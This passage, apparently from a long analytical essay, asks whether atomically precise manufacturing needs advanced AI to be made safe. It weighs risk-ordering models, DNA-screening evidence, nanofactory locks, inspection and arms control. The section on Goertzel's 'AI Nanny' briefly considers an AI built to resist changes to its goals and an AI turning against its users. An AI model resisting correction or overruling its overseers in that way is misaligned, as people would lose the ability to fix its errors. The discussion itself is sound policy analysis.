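The result changes if the risk from AI depends on when people build it, or if AI makes APM more dangerous. These numbers are also illustrations, not estimates:

| Assumption | AI first | APM first |
|---|---|---|
| *a*, *n* and *r* are all 0.1 | 10.9% | 19.0% |
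| AI is five times as dangerous in both orders | 50.5% | 55.0% |
| Cheap computers raise the AI risk to 15% after APM | 10.9% | 23.5% |
| Extra safety research cuts the AI risk to 5% after APM | 10.9% | 14.5% |
| Haste raises the AI risk to 20% if AI comes first | 20.8% | 19.0% |
| AI doubles the risk from APM | 28.0% | 19.0% |

With the original numbers, the order reverses if haste raises the AI risk from 10% to more than about 18% in the AI-first case only. This margin depends on *n*, which has to allow for the chance that nobody can build APM at all. As described earlier, Snodin estimated a 5% to 25% chance that the most powerful kind of APM is possible. If that chance is 20%, and APM would carry a 10% risk if people could build it, then *n* is only 2%. The total risk becomes 10.2% with AI first and 11.8% with APM first, and the order reverses if haste raises the AI risk from 10% to more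 than about 11.6%.

The calculation also assumes that people will build AI sooner or later. If they built APM and never built AI, the total in the first example would be 10%, slightly less than the 10.9% with AI first. Bostrom rejected this option because he thought humanity would have to face the dangers of superintelligence at some point. Nielsen thinks he was too dismissive of bans. Locks are worth having even though they do not stop a determined burglar, and public opposition seems to have stopped or greatly delayed some kinds of nuclear technology. Even if Bostrom is right about what happens eventually, a delay of several decades could give people time to make AI safer.

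### Why first does not mean fast

AI can arrive before atomically precise manufacturing (APM) because people speed AI up, because they slow APM down, or because AI was already ahead. The principle of differential technological development supports speeding up AI or slowing APM, depending on which technology is dangerous. If AI is dangerous, slowing APM still lets AI come first without rushing it. If AI is already far ahead, neither step is necessary, and speeding up AI adds to its risks without changing the order.

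Binder's model gives a rule for how long to wait, which Bostrom summarises as trading the background state risk against the one-off risk of superintelligence. Roughly, another year of delay is worthwhile if that year's safety work reduces the AI risk by more than the chance that something else destroys civilisation that year. More exactly, if *h* is the yearly background risk and *a* is the AI risk, people should wait as long as *a* is falling by more than *h*(1 − *a*) a year.

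Suppose that the AI risk is 20% today and falls by about a twentieth of its remaining value each year, and that a successful AI would end the background risk. If the background risk is 0.2% a year, the best time to build AI is about 33 years from now, when the AI risk has fallen to about 4%. If the background risk is 1% a year, the best delay is less than four years, and at 2% a year, waiting is not worthwhile. These numbers are again only illustrative. The arrival of APM could raise the background risk enough to make further delay too dangerous, but as long as nobody is close to building it, it adds almost nothing to the risk of waiting another year.

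Bostrom now makes a separate argument for speed in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, where he asks what would be best for people who are already alive, most of whom will otherwise die of ageing and disease. He assumes that they have 40 years left on average, and that a successful superintelligence could extend this to 1,400 years. Launching it immediately would then increase their life expectancy as long as the chance that it killed everyone was below about 97%, since 3% of 1,400 years is 42 years. He does not conclude that this gamble would be wise. In most of his models, which allow for safety progress and caution about risk, some delay is best when the initial danger is high.

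In many of these models, the best policy is to reach the necessary capability quickly and then pause before using it fully, which he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth". He reasons that researchers can probably learn more about safety from a finished system than from its predecessors, so the first months after building it would be the most useful time to pause. He also warns that pauses can go wrong, for example by driving the work into secret military programmes. A pause of a few months would do little harm if APM were still decades away, but it could do a great deal if a rival already had nanofactories.

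In *Full speed ahead*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström describes the paper as a case for accelerating AI and says he finds that position abhorrent in present circumstances. The 97% figure has little to do with APM, since it comes from the hope of curing ageing. In a note accompanying *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom says he left out the question of which timing would minimise existential risk. In 2002 he had proposed giving priority to maximising the chance of avoiding an existential catastrophe. Future generations count in full on that view, so even a very long delay can be worthwhile if it makes the transition safer. Someone who wants AI first to protect humanity from APM should therefore be more patient than someone who wants AI to live longer themselves.

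### A better order or a necessary one?

The two-order argument does not show that people need AI to survive APM. Its formula for the APM-first order includes (1 − n), the chance that people survive APM without AI, which is 90% in the first example. Bostrom's 2003 paper also allows for this possibility when it describes the risks that superintelligence would pose to people who had survived nanotechnology.

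Even a very high *n* would not prove that AI was necessary, because *n* is the risk under the safeguards that governments and companies would actually adopt. Those may be much worse than the best available safeguards, and the two-order argument does not establish how well the best ones would work. For example, if *n* were 90% because governments refused to inspect each other's factories, inspection might still be enough to make APM safe.

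Both men also discussed what to do without AI. In the paper that recommends early superintelligence, Bostrom imagines that a laboratory has just built a general-purpose assembler and that dangerous replicators are much easier to design than defences. He proposes that governments restrict and monitor the use of assemblers until they have deployed reliable defences, and use force as a last resort against countries that refuse to join. He did not expect this to be easy but evidently thought it might work.

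Yudkowsky was more pessimistic, but he had fallback plans. He suggested preparing designs for self-sufficient space stations so some people could survive a war on Earth. He also considered storing knowledge of AI and computing somewhere likely to survive a nuclear war, perhaps in Australia, so the survivors could build AI before nanotechnology the next time. These plans might save the species while billions died, so they would hardly make APM safe, but they show that even he did not regard extinction as certain if nanotechnology came first.

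In the AI-first formula, the total risk also cannot fall below *a*, the risk from the transition to AI, however well an aligned AI protects people from APM. If *a* is 10% and the AI controls nanofactories perfectly, so that *r* is zero, the total risk is still 10%.

### Tiny probabilities and vast stakes

A satirical post on the Effective Altruism Forum mocks the argument by exaggerating it. Its writer pretends to believe that friendly AI has a one in 10^40 chance of saving 10^52 future lives from grey goo, which works out to a trillion lives on average. At $3,000 per life, the writer concludes that humanity should be willing to spend $3 quadrillion on rushing to build friendly AI, more than twenty times the world's annual economic output. The writer adds that there is a tiny chance the number of future lives is infinite, so perhaps humanity should spend an infinite amount. The writer then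 asks for $1 million a year to do the job, preferably paid in cryptocurrency or into a Swiss bank account.

The joke's serious point is that if the stakes are large enough, almost any probability above zero will justify almost any spending, and nobody can check whether a probability is one in 10^40 or one in 10^60. The same reasoning can also support the opposite policy. If there is a one in 10^40 chance that rushing AI would destroy an otherwise safe future, the expected loss is also a trillion lives, and the writer should pay $3 quadrillion to prevent the project.

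This objection works against anyone who uses a tiny probability to demand money or haste, but it does not refute the two-order argument. That argument compares the chance of catastrophe under two sequences, and the number of future lives is the same in both, so that number doesn't affect which sequence is safer. Yudkowsky and Bostrom also thought that the risk from nanotechnology was substantial, not one in 10^40, though they had very little evidence for any particular number. Yudkowsky's rule was that people should not rely on this kind of calculation when small changes in the estimates would change the advice. The preference for AI first holds under many changes in the estimates, but the case for hurrying does not, since in one of the examples above an extra 1.6 percentage points of risk from AI reversed it.

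## What could AI do to make it safe, and would it help attackers as much?

AI could help make APM safe by designing defences, checking products before a nanofactory builds them, looking for hidden factories, helping governments keep agreements and perhaps overseeing the whole transition. Existing AI could do some of the checking and searching, but a defence against every possible replicator would probably take a superintelligence. Attackers could use much of the same AI. Faster research would probably shorten the time between the first dangerous machines and an adequate defence, but those machines might arrive before governments were ready.

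### Designing a defence before anyone attacks

The oldest proposal is the active shield, which Drexler described in *Engines of Creation*. It would consist of nanomachines that automatically find and destroy dangerous replicators. Drexler expected replicators to be far simpler to design than shields, just as a bacterium is far simpler than an immune system. He also thought that engineers would need assemblers to build a shield, and that by then someone could already build a dangerous replicator. Designing the shield in advance would help, but he did not think it could prevent a period of danger.

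He proposed to develop shields through a game in which engineers, hobbyists and automated design systems would invent both replicators and defences. They would test these against each other inside tiny sealed laboratories that destroy their contents if anyone opens them. A program called EURISKO had already evolved winning fleets for a naval war game, so he thought software could help both sides. The best shields would then go through trials in Earthlike habitats in space.

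Drexler expected the defence to win because cells and bodies have held off molecular invaders for a billion years. Defenders can stockpile resources and prepare their positions, and a body that recognises a germ can mobilise all its resources against it. But the active shield depends on one side having already won the arms race. Drexler assumed that whoever built assemblers first would use that lead to stop rivals from catching up, so the shield would face only what someone could gather in secret. He admitted that nobody could easily predict the result of an open arms race between two powers with assemblers.

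AI would speed up the engineering of defences. Drexler reasoned that if automated engineers worked a million times faster than people, one year would give defenders a million years' worth of engineering, perhaps enough to build a shield against every physically possible threat. This is too optimistic, because engineers also have to run experiments. If a fifteen-year programme includes one year of watching how a shield behaves in a living ecosystem, even infinitely fast designers would need that year. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, by Will MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, predicts that AI will speed up fields that rely on reasoning or simulation much more than fields that need slow or expensive experiments.

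Drexler did not think these automated engineers had to resemble human minds. He liked a proposal called Agora, a marketplace in which simple programs would sell each other services. Some would suggest changes to a design, and others would analyse those changes. Narrow tools like these might be enough to design a shield against familiar kinds of replicator, but anticipating every attack that physics allows would probably take a superintelligence.

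A shield could also provoke the war it was meant to prevent, because rivals might strike before it took away their deterrent, as MacAskill and Moorhouse warn of missile defences. Drexler's answer was to build shields that protect everyone, such as a space-based system that no general can command and that fires at any massive flight of missiles, whoever launched them. Rival governments could inspect its key parts. That might work for missiles, because a thousand simultaneous launches are almost certainly an attack. Shielding against nanomachines would be harder, because the system would have to distinguish weapons from medical devices of about the same size.

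### Defenders that copy themselves

The inventor Ray Kurzweil (2006) also wanted an immune system made of nanomachines, and he debated its design with Freitas. In Freitas's version, defenders would detect a hostile replicator, quickly design machines to destroy it and manufacture them in large numbers. The defending machines would not copy themselves. Kurzweil thought this would work at first but fail once the hostile machines became intelligent enough. He thought the defence would eventually have to self-replicate, as biological immune systems do.

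Kurzweil worried most about a hidden attack. Replicators would first spread through the whole biosphere while using only one in a thousand trillion of its carbon atoms, or a few kilograms of machines at most. At a signal, they would all start multiplying where they were. He estimated that they would then destroy the biosphere in about 90 minutes. Growing a thousand-trillion-fold takes about 50 doublings, so each would last about 108 seconds, close to the 100 seconds that Freitas assumed for his fastest machines. Kurzweil left out waste heat, which would stretch the attack to at least weeks on Freitas's main estimate. But even if the attack took weeks, it would be far too late to start designing a defence.

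This scenario is a good argument for having defenders in place everywhere beforehand. It also creates the main difficulty with Kurzweil's proposal, one he raised himself. A self-copying defence that spread quietly through the biosphere would look just like the first stage of the attack, and other governments would have no obvious way to tell them apart. Joy also worried that such a shield might turn on us. Kurzweil replied that people have autoimmune diseases and are still better off with an immune system, although an autoimmune disease kills only one person at a time.

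One precaution is a "broadcast architecture", in which each machine receives its instructions from a central computer instead of carrying a full copy of them. Operators could then end the broadcast to stop the machines from multiplying. Kurzweil thought this would make nanotechnology inherently safer than biology, but he accepted that a determined person could get around it.

Kurzweil also argued that a defence has to be more intelligent than the threat. If so, no fixed level of AI would be enough. Narrow tools could protect people from replicators designed by human engineers, but defenders would need a superintelligence if the attacker had one. In *Testimony of Ray Kurzweil on the Societal Implications of Nanotechnology*, he took some comfort from people's relative success against software viruses. But programmers often write the cure for a computer virus after it has done some damage, and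 people might not have time to develop a cure for a free-living replicator once it starts to spread.

### Checking a design before a factory builds it

Stopping a factory from making a dangerous machine would be much easier than finding the machine afterwards. In *Unbounding the Future*, Drexler and his co-authors suggested separating experimental devices from approved products. The chapter *Safety, Accidents, and Abuse* explains that devices that had passed inspection could become cheap and abundant, so people could have what they wanted without breaking safety rules. AI could do much of that inspection by reading each design file and predicting what the product would do.

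The closest working example is the screening of DNA orders. A customer sends a company a file with a genetic sequence, and the company makes the molecule. Many companies first compare the sequence with a database of dangerous pathogens and toxins, and check whether the customer has a good reason to want it. Ordinary software can do the comparison. A group of companies has screened orders voluntarily since 2009.

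This works well for known dangers. *Inter-tool analysis of a NIST dataset* (Laird, Flyangolts and colleagues, 2025) describes how the US standards agency NIST sent developers of screening tools a set of sequences without telling them which were dangerous. Every tool flagged more than 95% of the dangerous sequences and classified more than 97% of all the sequences correctly. When the tools disagreed, usually only one differed from the rest, so companies could catch many mistakes by running several tools and comparing the answers. Drexler recommended much the same thing in 1986, suggesting that several programmers solve a problem independently and let their programs vote.

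Even so, a tool that misses 5% of dangerous files would be a poor safeguard for a nanofactory. Someone who submitted 20 versions of a weapon, each with an independent 5% chance of getting through, would have a 64% chance of getting at least one through. The blocked attempts would raise alarms, so the safeguard would work much better if someone investigated them.

AI can redesign a dangerous protein so that its sequence looks quite different but it may still do the same thing, which makes it harder to detect. *Toward AI-Resilient Screening of Nucleic Acid Synthesis Orders* found that some screening tools missed many sequences altered this way. The tools' developers then wrote patches and sent them out before the findings appeared in *Science*, according to the Hindustan Times' *Biosecurity needs upkeep. India can make it affordable*. *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools*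 (Wittmann, Wheeler and colleagues, 2026) gave four patched tools a harder test by cutting the redesigned sequences into short pieces. Two tools still detected them reliably, and upgraded versions of the other two did better than before.

Screening could still miss a danger that resembles nothing in the database. According to *Beyond sequence similarity*, current tools can rule out only known hazards and their close variants, and they also flag harmless sequences from regulated organisms. A vote among several tools would not help much if they all looked for resemblance. A tool that predicts what a sequence does would solve this, though Wittmann and colleagues say that none is ready for use. But today's design tools seem largely unable to make working proteins that look so unfamiliar. The first complete virus genomes designed by AI, which infect only bacteria, also resembled natural ones closely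 enough for screening to detect them. *ADAPT* still treats them as an early sign of abilities that screening rules were not written for.

### Why a nanofactory would be harder to guard

DNA screeners can compare orders against a catalogue of pathogens that evolved in nature. No such catalogue exists for dangerous nanomachines, so an AI checking product files would have to work out from scratch what each design could do, which DNA screening cannot yet do. One answer is to refuse any file whose function the checker cannot establish, which puts the burden of proof on the designer. That would be safer, but it would also block many harmless inventions and give people more reason to get hold of an unrestricted machine.

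A customer could also order harmless-looking parts from several factories and put them together at home. Software makes the problem worse, because a small aircraft might pass inspection as a crop sprayer and become a weapon when its owner installed a different program. No AI, however intelligent, could detect that from the design file, because the dangerous program would not be in it yet.

The US government has just written a rule for DNA that closely resembles a nanofactory lock. According to NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, the White House issued a policy on November 5, 2026 covering benchtop synthesisers, which print DNA in a customer's own laboratory. The machine must refuse any job that a government-tested screening tool has not authorised, with limited exceptions for offline use. The policy comes fully into force in October 2027,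 but it applies only to people and organisations that receive federal research money. An open letter supporting mandatory screening had already asked DNA suppliers and the makers of these machines to check requests.

There is an important difference, however. A DNA synthesiser cannot print another synthesiser, but a nanofactory could make the parts of another nanofactory. The most valuable thing an attacker could order is therefore a factory without a lock. If a checker let that one file through, it would never see that customer's orders again. (A factory that can make only a limited range of products would avoid some of this trouble.)

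The biggest weakness of DNA screening is that some suppliers don't do it, which has little to do with the quality of the tools. *Compounding Asymmetries in Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* (Zakaria, Peresson and colleagues, 2026) reports that only a small fraction of more than 700 known suppliers have publicly identifiable screening. Staff at the Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, had a short fragment of a dangerous virus's genome delivered to a shared office without being asked any questions. IFP's *How to Secure the DNA Supply Chain* (2026) observes that bad actors don't need AI to evade detection if they can order from a company that doesn't screen.

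They think screening can work even if some suppliers don't take part. In their model, it achieves little when few companies do it, but protection improves rapidly once more than 50–60% take part, and they aim for 80%. They compare it to LoJack, a hidden radio transmitter that helps police find stolen cars. Car theft fell sharply in cities that adopted LoJack, although fewer than 2% of cars had one, because thieves could not tell which cars to avoid. ChinaTalk's *How the US and China Can Cooperate on AI Biorisk* argues instead that one badly regulated supplier can defeat the whole system. Both could be right about different people, because uncertainty about which suppliers screen deters someone who is afraid of prison but might not deter a government or a suicidal cult. It would also not stop someone who already owned an unlocked nanofactory.

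Existing AI already helps to check customers who order synthetic nucleic acids. Cost is a major reason why companies do not check their customers, according to *Evaluating AI-assisted customer verification for synthetic nucleic acid screening*. IFP cites a study in which AI reduced the cost of a check from $14.04 to $1.18 per customer and was at least as accurate as a human reviewer. Lower costs could matter a great deal with nanofactories. If people ordered a billion products a day and the checker wrongly flagged 1%, someone would have to review ten million orders daily. Existing AI and ordinary software could therefore do a useful share of the checking. Unfamiliar designs would require new narrow tools that were about as good at analysing machines as the attacker's tools were at designing them.

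### Looking for hidden factories

Drexler doubted that inspectors could find illicit work on APM by ordinary means. A replicator is microscopic, unlike a reactor or a missile system. AI could help by searching satellite images, purchases and electricity records for signs of a hidden factory. It already does similar work in video surveillance. In his 2002 paper, Bostrom thought surveillance technology was worth promoting because it would make regulations easier to enforce.

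How well this would work depends on the size of the factory. At Phoenix's estimate of 200 kilowatt-hours per kilogram, a factory making a tonne of weapons a day would use about 8 megawatts, which an electricity company would notice. A factory making a kilogram a day would use about 8 kilowatts, roughly as much as charging an electric car. No AI, however intelligent, could identify that factory from electricity records alone.

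False alarms would be another problem. Suppose there were 100 illicit factories among ten million buildings, and an AI recognised 99% of the factories but wrongly flagged 1% of the other buildings. It would find 99 factories and raise about 100,000 false alarms, so only about one alarm in a thousand would be real. Inspectors would need either independent evidence or the right to enter many innocent people's homes.

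Existing AI and narrow tools are probably good enough for this task, because the limiting factors are sensors and legal access. Finding free-living replicators would be much harder. Freitas's scheme used about 10^21 microscopic monitors, and an AI could not replace them by analyzing satellite pictures more thoroughly. MacAskill and Moorhouse add that surveillance that helps catch terrorists can also help an authoritarian government identify dissenters.

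### Helping governments keep agreements

According to Drexler, verifying an arms agreement would require each side's experts to inspect the other's laboratories constantly and closely. Few governments would allow that, since the inspectors would learn their secrets. An AI inspector could perhaps examine everything, report only whether a government had broken the agreement, and then delete what it had seen.

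MacAskill and Moorhouse go further, suggesting that two countries might build "treaty bots" to enforce an agreement between them, or program their automated armies so that they could not break it. Each government would have to be certain that the AI would do what its builders promised and that nobody had tampered with it, but there is no generally accepted way to prove this, even to a friendly customer. MacAskill and Moorhouse also warn that such agreements could last indefinitely, even if both sides came to regret them. A treaty written in the first weeks of APM, when people understood the technology least, might be a bad one to make permanent.

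A more modest approach could start with existing AI, or with no AI. ChinaTalk recommends DNA screening as a topic for talks between the United States and China because it is narrow, relatively easy to verify and cheap for both sides. One way to verify it is to place test orders that a supplier should refuse, as NIST will do under the new American policy. Governments could test each other's nanofactories the same way, but only those they knew about.

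### An AI in charge of everything

The most ambitious proposal is to let one AI manage the whole transition. In a 2012 article, the AI researcher Ben Goertzel described an "AI Nanny" (or "AGI Nanny", for "artificial general intelligence"). It would be somewhat more intelligent than people and control a worldwide surveillance system and a large force of robots. It would stop anyone from developing technologies that threatened its mission, and hand over control to a more intelligent AI within 200 years. Its makers would design it to strongly resist changing its goals or rapidly increasing its own intelligence. It would also try to end scarcity, so it might build nanofactories itself.

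If the Nanny worked, it would remove several of the problems above. As a single authority, it would have no rival to race against, and it could delay APM until a defence was ready. But it would have to be powerful enough to overrule every government while staying within the limits its makers had set. An AI that turned against its users would itself be a catastrophe. If the makers chose slightly wrong goals, the Nanny's resistance to change would make the mistake very hard to correct.

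Someone would also have to choose those goals for everyone. In *Superintelligence: Fears, Promises and Potentials* (2015), Goertzel criticises what he sees as elitism in Bostrom and Yudkowsky, including the idea that it might be best for a small group to develop advanced AI in secret. Much the same criticism applies to the Nanny. Governments that expected to lose power to it might attack the project before it was finished, just as they might attack an unfinished shield.

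This is the only task that plainly requires an AI more capable than people in general, but it is also the task APM gives the least reason to attempt. Governments could run the checks, searches and inspections themselves with more limited tools. A Nanny would be necessary only if they could not cooperate well enough to do that, and then they probably would not agree to build one either.

### Would faster research shorten the danger?

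Bostrom argued that superintelligence would shorten the vulnerable period by speeding up research on nanotechnology. For example, if an attack needs five years of research and a defence needs 15, a tenfold speed-up would cut the gap from ten years to one.

But a finished design does not protect anyone. Governments have to approve the defence, factories have to make it and people have to install it all over the world. Suppose that this takes three years and that AI cannot speed it up:

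| Assumption | Attack possible after | Defence in place after | Vulnerable period |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 5 years | 18 years | 13 years |
| AI makes all research 10 times faster | 6 months | 4.5 years | 4 years |
| AI makes all research 100 times faster | 18 days | 3.2 years | 3.1 years |
| AI makes attack research 10 times faster and defence research 3 times faster | 6 months | 8 years | 7.5 years |
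| Only the defenders have the AI (10 times faster) | 5 years | 4.5 years | None |

Bostrom's claim holds up better under this test than one might expect. AI that makes attack research ten times faster lengthens the vulnerable period only if it makes defence research less than about 1.4 times faster. But most of the remaining danger now comes from slow institutions, which faster research can do very little about. Going from a tenfold to a hundredfold speed-up saves less than a year.

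The total risk also depends on how dangerous each year is. Four years is about a third of 13, so the total risk would still rise if AI made each year more than about three times as dangerous. AI might do that by allowing many more groups to design a replicator.

A second problem is that the danger would begin sooner. Suppose governments could restrict and inspect nanofactories well enough to keep people safe for the time being, but needed four years to agree on how. Without AI, the first attack would be possible after five years, a year after they agreed. If AI sped up research tenfold, the first attack would be possible after six months, and people would have neither inspection nor a shield for the next three and a half years. In this case AI would make people less safe, even though it shortened the wait for the shield.

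The last row of the table is the most encouraging, and it resembles Drexler's plan for a leading power that keeps its advantage. Bostrom made a similar point in 2002, writing that developments which help attack and defence equally are neutral for security unless responsible countries make them. Who has the AI therefore matters most, and keeping it from attackers would be difficult. ChinaTalk notes that China's AI is more open-source than America's, which makes it harder to control through built-in safeguards. If anyone can download the software, defenders cannot rely on being the only ones to use it.

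*How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?* (Nielsen, 2024) makes the related point that an obedient superintelligence could do enormous damage in the wrong hands. Nielsen also thinks some dangers may have no defence, and counts an easily made form of grey goo as a plausible example. The only protection would then be to stop anyone from developing it, and AI would just bring the disaster forward from five years away to six months away. His evidence is that something like grey goo has happened at least twice, when life began and when microbes filled the air with oxygen. Those events show that replicators can transform a planet, but they took millions of years and met no organised resistance. Drexler's evidence from immune systems does concern defence, but bodies have only had to fight organisms that evolved. Neither argument comes close to settling whether a shield is possible.

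### Dangerous inventions in quick succession

APM might arrive alongside other destructive technologies. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect AI to compress a century of technological progress into less than a decade, which they think might bring dangers such as engineered pathogens that kill nearly everyone they infect, far larger nuclear arsenals and swarms of tiny armed drones. They calculate that a large aircraft hangar could hold one insect-sized drone for every person on Earth. They also list APM, both as a danger in itself and as a way of making the others. They think this burst of progress would raise the yearly risk of a global catastrophe for many years.

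They think institutions would not speed up to match. They imagine the technology of 1925 to 2025 arriving within ten years. In that history, the United States drops the atomic bomb three months after starting the Manhattan Project, and the Cuban missile crisis lasts 31 hours. Even in a real emergency, the American drug regulator did not meet to consider the first COVID-19 vaccine until almost a month after the company announced its trial results, and the regulator's rules required 15 days' public notice. IFP adds that the vaccine rollout was the fastest in history but still left poor countries waiting more than two years for adequate coverage.

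If ten dangerous technologies arrived over a century and governments needed three years to deal with each, they would often face none and usually no more than one at a time. If all ten arrived within a decade, governments would face about three at once. The total work would be the same, so this would be worse only if governments handled three dangers at once less well than one at a time, which seems likely. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that fast progress would be different enough to need preparation, but not that it would be worse overall, since it would also bring better defences and AI advisers.

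They also argue that people can't leave every problem to a superintelligence, because some dangers may arrive before it does and some solutions, such as reforming slow institutions, are feasible only if people start early. They recommend removing rules that make it unnecessarily hard for governments to use advanced AI. For APM, governments could decide in advance who may approve a defence, who will pay for it and how to install it. In the example above, reducing the installation time from three years to one would cut the vulnerable period from four years to two, which is more than even faster research could achieve.

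## Can it be made safe without advanced AI?

Whether atomically precise manufacturing needs advanced AI to be safe depends on the danger. Engineers could probably make it safe against accidents without advanced AI, and governments could make it much harder for criminals and terrorists to misuse. But neither engineers nor other governments have a reliable way to stop a determined government from building unrestricted nanofactories and arming itself with them.

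### Machines that cannot run wild

The simplest safeguard is to leave out the abilities a runaway machine would need. In *Safe Exponential Manufacturing*, Phoenix and Drexler argued that production could keep doubling without any machine that copies itself. A factory's specialised tools could together make the parts of a second factory, although no single tool could make another like itself. Jacobstein's *Foresight Guidelines for Responsible Nanotechnology Development* (2006) compares a machine taken out of such a factory to a light bulb taken out of its socket.

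Phoenix and Drexler wrote that machinery for atomically precise manufacturing would not need to move about, use natural resources or mutate gradually. They wanted governments to ban anything resembling a dangerous replicator, though they accepted that someone could still build one with great difficulty and little to gain. Their paper was only partly reassuring, although Foresight Institute's *Drexler Calms Fears of Runaway Replicators* (2004) presented it as reassurance. Phoenix and Drexler expected weapons to be easier to build than replicators and to attract more investment, so they thought the danger was best treated as a problem of military competition and arms control.

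Some useful machines might have to copy themselves anyway. Freitas and Merkle recommend that these use the broadcast architecture described earlier, in which a central computer sends instructions to many simple builders, for example as pulses of pressure. Cells work similarly, since the nucleus sends RNA messages to as many as ten million ribosomes. But a virus can take over a cell by supplying its own messages, and the ribosomes then build viral proteins. An attacker with a transmitter could do the same to builders that accepted any signal, so engineers would have to encrypt the instructions. The physicist Freeman Dyson found this the most interesting of the proposed safeguards, and wondered whether cells had evolved a form of encryption against viruses.

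The vitamin architecture makes copying depend on a substance that does not exist in nature. If each new machine needs one molecule of it and someone spills a thousand molecules, the machines can make only a thousand copies, or about ten doublings, however fast they work. Drexler's replicator would need more than a hundred doublings to match the mass of the biosphere. A similar approach has worked in bacteria. In 2015, groups at Harvard and Yale redesigned *E. coli* to depend on an artificial amino acid, and their best strains left no detectable survivors among hundreds of billions of cells deprived of it.

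Engineers can combine the two architectures. Freitas and Merkle describe a system in which tiny robotic arms on two surfaces build more arms, doubling their number from one to two to four and so on. The arms get their power, control signals and ready-made parts from outside. The doubling ends, at the latest, when arms cover both surfaces.

Another safeguard prevents machines from evolving. The Foresight Institute's 2000 guidelines recommend that any machine carrying its own blueprint should encrypt it. A single copying error would then turn the blueprint into random data, leaving no slightly different machine for natural selection to act on. Engineers would have to choose the cipher carefully, because some common methods scramble only a short block around the error and leave the rest readable.

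None of these safeguards requires AI. They should work very well for people who want a safe machine, but someone who wants a dangerous one would leave them out.

### A factory that makes only some things

To stop people from ordering weapons, Drexler prefers restricted nanofactories, whose range of products manufacturers could widen carefully over time. He told Open Philanthropy that, without tools as capable as a general-purpose nanofactory, it would be very difficult to convert a well-designed restricted factory into one that could make dangerous weapons. Anyone who had such tools would hardly need to convert a restricted factory.

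Manufacturers could put the restriction in the software or in the machinery. Software locks are cheap and easy to update, but people regularly break the locks on phones and games consoles. A mechanical restriction would be stronger. Drexler expects a general-purpose factory to contain many specialised mechanisms, each suited to particular molecules, and a manufacturer could leave some of them out. For example, a factory that could not handle nitrogen would be unable to make most military explosives, whatever design file someone gave it, but it would also be unable to make most medicines.

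The more useful products a factory can make, the harder it is to keep it from making weapons. A factory that makes only water filters is safe but not very useful, while one that makes small aircraft can make most of an armed drone. It would be much easier to stop household factories from making parts for other factories. The public would lose little, because a guarded plant could still double its own capacity and ship finished household factories.

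However, such plants would have to contain unrestricted factories. Suppose thieves have a one in a thousand chance each year of stealing any particular one. With a thousand unrestricted factories, the chance of at least one theft is 63% a year. With ten, it is 1% a year, which adds up to 39% over 50 years. Drexler thought that policies like those for nuclear weapons could probably control access to nanofactories, and there is no confirmed case of anyone stealing a nuclear warhead. But a thief could use a stolen unrestricted factory to make more of them, which is impossible with a warhead.

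### The Foresight Guidelines

The most detailed set of rules for APM came out of a workshop in Monterey, California, in February 1999, attended by Drexler, Merkle, Christine Peterson and at least nine others. Under the June 2000 version, artificial replicators must not be able to copy themselves in a natural, uncontrolled environment. It also calls for audit trails of what replicating systems have made, and suggests building machines that stop working after a set date. People could have the products of APM freely unless this threatened global security, but only those who had agreed to the rules could have the means of developing new ones.

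The Foresight Institute hoped insurers would give discounts to companies that complied with its rules. Later versions of the rules might also rely on laboratory certificates, random inspections and heavy penalties. In 2004, Jacobstein presented the rules as scorecards for self-assessment. In the 2006 version, researchers, companies and governments rate their own compliance from 0 to 5.

The precedent was the safety rules that the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) wrote for genetic engineering in the 1970s. Privately funded researchers voluntarily submitted their projects for review, and the NIH later relaxed the rules. This shows that scientists can regulate themselves, but biologists already had the technology and could see what they were regulating. They were also not competing to build weapons with it, and higher insurance premiums would not deter an army that wanted unrestricted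 nanofactories.

Governments have shown little interest in such rules. According to Freitas and Merkle, the US House of Representatives passed a bill in 2003 that called for a study of safety standards covering self-replicating machines, encryption and defensive technologies. The final law called only for a study of whether "molecular self-assembly" was technically feasible, which led to the National Academies' review of Drexler's work. Zyvex was the first company to support the Guidelines, but Freitas and Merkle, who had helped write them, both worked there.

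Jacobstein admits that a sophisticated and determined adversary could get around most guidelines and built-in controls. Stopping one might require constant monitoring and an "immune system" of protective machines. Such a system would be an active shield, the safeguard for which help from advanced AI would matter most.

### Licences, inspectors and an international authority

Phoenix and Treder's Center for Responsible Nanotechnology wanted to use international institutions to make the technology safe. The Kurzweil Library's *Molecular Manufacturing* (2003) reports that Phoenix thought at the time that some sort of international administration would probably be necessary. He listed a black market in nanofactories among the dangers. Treder wanted precautions against an arms race, but also wanted to prevent a monopoly by any one country, bloc or company and to share the benefits as widely as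 possible.

Sharing would help with safety as well as fairness. People who can lawfully get cheap goods from a restricted factory have less reason to buy an illegal one, and a government with a share in a joint programme has less reason to start its own. Drexler likewise advised governments to develop APM cooperatively and openly. He worried that treating it mainly as an arms control problem would lead them to prepare for resource conflicts that APM could make obsolete.

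In *Designing a Nano-Safe Future*, Umbrello proposes international regulators who can watch governments, companies and rogue groups and intervene when necessary. As long as the technology remains speculative, he prefers "soft law", standards without legal force that regulators can update quickly. Soft law would be a sensible start, but it gives nobody the power to enter a laboratory and shut it down.

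Inspectors with that power would be much better at catching development than production. Suppose they visit a fifth of all known laboratories each year, chosen at random. A laboratory that needs ten years to develop a nanofactory has an 89% chance of at least one visit. A laboratory that already has a nanofactory and needs three days to make a batch of weapons has about a one in 600 chance of a visit in that time. Permanent inspectors would catch production at licensed factories, but they would not find unlicensed ones.

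### How far arms control is a guide

Governments have tried to control nuclear, chemical and biological weapons for decades, with mixed results.

| | Nuclear | Chemical | Biological | APM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Material to track | Enriched uranium or plutonium | Certain precursor chemicals | Cultures of dangerous microbes | Nothing rare |
| Plant needed | Reactors or enrichment plants | Chemical works | Possibly a small laboratory | A large project at first, then perhaps a desktop machine |
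| Can a stolen sample multiply? | No | No | Yes | Yes, if it is an unrestricted factory |
| International inspectorate | Yes | Yes | No | No |

Controls on nuclear weapons have worked fairly well. Only ten countries have ever built them, far fewer than could have, although inspectors missed a large secret programme in Iraq before the 1991 Gulf War. The Chemical Weapons Convention also has a good record. In 2023 its inspectors confirmed that members had destroyed all declared stockpiles, though investigators found that Syria had used sarin after joining. The Biological Weapons Convention has done worst, since the Soviet Union broke it on a huge scale almost from the start.

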